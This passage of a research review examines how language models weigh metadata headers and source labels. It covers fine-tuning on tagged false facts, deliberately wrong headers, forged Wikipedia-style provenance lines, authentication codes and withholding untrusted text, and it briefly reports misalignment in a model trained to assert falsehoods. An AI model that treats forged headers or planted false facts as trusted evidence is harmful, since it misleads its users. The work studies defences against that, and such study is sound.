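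A model can learn to rely heavily on a tag even if some of its training examples have none. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented false facts. A metadata tag above each document stated the fact, and the document treated it as true. They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag stating an irrelevant fact, so that the model would behave normally when the tag had no bearing on the request.

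The researchers then put false facts that the model had never seen into the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model followed the false fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The 9% understates how often the original model followed the false fact, because it often did so but named the tag as the source.

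This is roughly what the log-odds account predicts, because the tag had always been accurate about the document below it. The tagless requests were part of a larger mixture, so the result doesn't isolate their effect. The tag's influence also had limits. When a question assumed the true fact, or the user cited authorities against the false one, the model held to the false fact less often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had fine-tuned on a single false fact each.

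### Adding wrong headers on purpose

Adding deliberate errors to headers would directly weaken them as evidence. Suppose a developer takes equal numbers of Wikipedia articles and forum posts and swaps the headers on a fixed share of each. The table shows how much evidence a header would then give an ideal predictor, and how much forum-like text would cancel a Wikipedia header if each token gave 0.05 nats of evidence for a forum post.

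| Share of headers that are wrong | Value of the header | Tokens needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 92 |
| 5% | 2.9 nats | 59 |
| 10% | 2.2 nats | 44 |
| 25% | 1.1 nats | 22 |
| 50% | 0 nats | 0 |

Including wrong headers in training would also expose the model to conflicts, so it would not have to generalise to combinations it had never seen. This exposure may matter more than the exact error rate, but the pattern of errors would also have to resemble the one expected in use.

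None of the pretraining experiments covered here added wrong headers at a known rate. The closest test is another experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who made the reliable tag right for only some aliases and the unreliable tag wrong for the same share. When that share was 50%, the tags carried no information and did not affect which definitions the model absorbed. That depended instead on whether the definitions fit the answers in its training data.

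When the share was 95%, the tag influenced the model more than the answers did. The model absorbed false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one. An ideal learner would do the reverse, because the answers gave direct evidence about each alias, while the tag provided only 2.9 nats of evidence. An error rate of 5% may therefore be too low to make a model check a source's claims against other evidence. The test was hard, though, because the model had to connect definitions and answers from separate documents.

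Stating a header's error rate in the prompt would be easier than training, but models differ in how they respond to such statements. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability increased, Gemma's rate of deferring to those answers rose from 1.3% to 8.8% and then 58.6%. Claude's rates were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. Qwen3-32B deferred at similar rates whether the stated reliability was low or high.

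A model can shift toward a source's answer even when the source's stated accuracy is zero. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's choice and the predictor's stated accuracy. With four options, an accuracy of 25% makes the choice uninformative, and an accuracy of 0% rules the chosen option out. Both models still shifted substantially toward the predictor's choice at both accuracies, and they shifted further at 1% than at 5%.

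The correct adjustment can be large. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) calculates how many examples a description of a task is worth to an ideal learner. In one setting, a stated reliability of 50% reduced that number from 34.6 to 5.7.

### Fine-tuning on conflicts

A developer could also collect cases in which sources disagree, mark the right answers and fine-tune a model on them. The log-odds account predicts that the model will learn whatever pattern the right answers follow. If the right answer always agrees with the header, the model should follow headers more, including false ones.

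*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding a model for following any retrieved passage teaches something different from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. The paper recommends pairing each question with a genuine update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, then counting both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer. It also recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively the claim is written, which would show whether the model had learned to follow the header or the content.

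*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) is an early example of such training. According to Schuster and colleagues, it trains models to use information about a source's credibility when they write an answer. Someone has to supply that information. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with other documents, then passes the estimate to the model or uses it to adjust the model's attention. This removes the need for human labels, but it could favour a false claim that appears in many documents unless the method can recognise copies.

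A model can fail by misjudging how reliable a source is, or by judging correctly but making too little use of that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these failures by attributing altered answers to real news sites with known reliability scores. The distinction matters for training because more practice at rating sources would not help a model that already rates them correctly.

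Schuster and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, the tendency of models to switch to a less official source when its claim appears twice. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-3-4B, called the student, to match the original model, called the teacher. The teacher saw each pair of conflicting tables once, while the student also saw versions with one table repeated. The training loss was

L = 0.2 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, with repetition).

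KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities differ from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second trains it to give the same answer when a table appears twice. The training set contained 1,500 pairs based on only 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used different entities, with governments and social media users as sources.

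Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points, in comparisons between a government's claim and a claim with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government's claim, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. In comparisons between governments and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for governments rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

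The training moved the model closer to an ideal reader but didn't teach it which source was right, because the student model inherited the teacher's preferences, good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that a program could delete the duplicate tables in their setting. Deleting duplicates is harder in real documents, where the same claim appears in different words, and the researchers don't know whether their method would still work there.

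### Anyone can type a header

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance, or information about where a message comes from. Claimed provenance is any statement in the text about its own origin, such as a typed web address. Role-based provenance is the message's place in the conversation format, such as tool output. Authenticated provenance is established by a check outside the text.

They argue that a model can't identify a text's origin if two sources could produce exactly the same characters. Suppose a forum user types "en.wikipedia.org" above a paragraph about Sydney that Wikipedia could also have published. No calculation on those characters can determine with certainty which source the text came from. If the model gives extra weight to Wikipedia, anyone can get that weight by typing its name.

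Accurate training data can't solve this, as the log-odds formula shows. If 1% of forum posts carried the Wikipedia line in training, the model learned to treat the line as 4.6 nats of evidence that a document came from Wikipedia. But a forger includes the line every time, so it provides ln(0.99/1), or about −0.01 nats, of evidence against forgery. The rest of the text helps little if the forger imitates Wikipedia's style.

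Authentication requires something a forger can't produce. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a message authentication code, a short string computed from the message with a secret key. A program outside the model checks the code, and someone without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid one.

Even a perfect check of a document's origin doesn't establish that its content is true. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove this by imagining the same signed statement in two worlds. The statement is true in one world and false in the other because the signer was mistaken. A program that receives only the statement and its signature must treat both worlds alike. An authenticated Wikipedia header above the claim about Sydney would show only that Wikipedia had published the mistake.

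### Withholding text instead of labelling it

A developer who knows which texts are untrustworthy could remove them before the model reads them. In a pilot study in October 2026, Alpay and Alpay compared removing such texts with labelling them. They invented 32 cases about matters such as who had said something or whether a person had agreed to share information. They paired each original record with zero, one or five copies of a summary that contradicted it.

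The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered one yes-or-no question per case, with the answer options in both orders. The table shows its number of correct answers out of 64.

| What the model read | No summary | One summary | Five summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, without source labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| All text, with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Source labels, summaries withheld | 45 | 45 | 45 |

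Labels helped when nothing contradicted the original record. When five summaries contradicted it, accuracy fell to 32 of 64, which is chance level, even though the labels identified them as summaries and the instructions gave priority to original records. Compared with the version without summaries, 17 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

Accuracy stayed at 45 when the summaries were withheld because the prompts were then identical. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to resist the summaries. The filter also relied on correct labels, and the model still got 19 answers wrong.

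The model has only half a billion parameters, and it often responded to the order of the options rather than their meaning. With labels and no summaries, swapping the options changed its answer in 19 of 32 cases. The drop from 45 to 32 is therefore poor evidence about how well larger models use labels. Since a model can't follow a passage it never receives, the advantage of withholding text doesn't depend on the model's size.

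### The cost of always obeying or always ignoring headers

A model that always obeys headers inherits every false one, and a model that always follows content can't benefit from accurate ones. Kawada and Kellis calculated a similar trade-off for models that receive suggested answers. A source improves a model's accuracy only if its reliability exceeds

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋),

where G is the model's accuracy without help, P₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. (The formula assumes that correct suggestions lead to higher accuracy than wrong ones.)

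Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model scores 50% alone, 90% after correct suggestions and 30% after wrong ones. It benefits from any source that is right more than a third of the time. If a strong model scores 80%, 95% and 45%, it benefits only from a source that is right more than 70% of the time. A source that is right half the time would raise the weak model's accuracy to 60% and lower the strong model's to 70%.

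For all nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, the best policy for consulting a source depended on how well the model could already solve the problem. They also estimated the effect of fixed policies when the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave an answer close to the correct one. Compared with consulting the source only when it helped, always consulting it lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points, and never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Ignoring a fairly reliable source was therefore worse than always consulting it, but the source's errors did not come from an attacker choosing when to mislead.

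Training a model to go along with false statements may have side effects too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts and found more misaligned behaviour when the model's activations still favoured the truth. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this leftover knowledge by translating their model's activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far less often than in the original model, so their training may have avoided the problem, though they didn't test for misalignment in this way.

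Whether a model obeys or ignores headers also affects Hubinger and colleagues' plan to prompt a model with a future date. Training on wrong headers would make the model harder to fool with forged ones, but also harder to steer with a future date. A separate, authenticated channel could let the developer set the date while the model treats any header inside the document as an ordinary claim. The model would then have to use the authenticated date as an instruction about what to predict, because authentication confirms who set the date, not that the document comes from the future.
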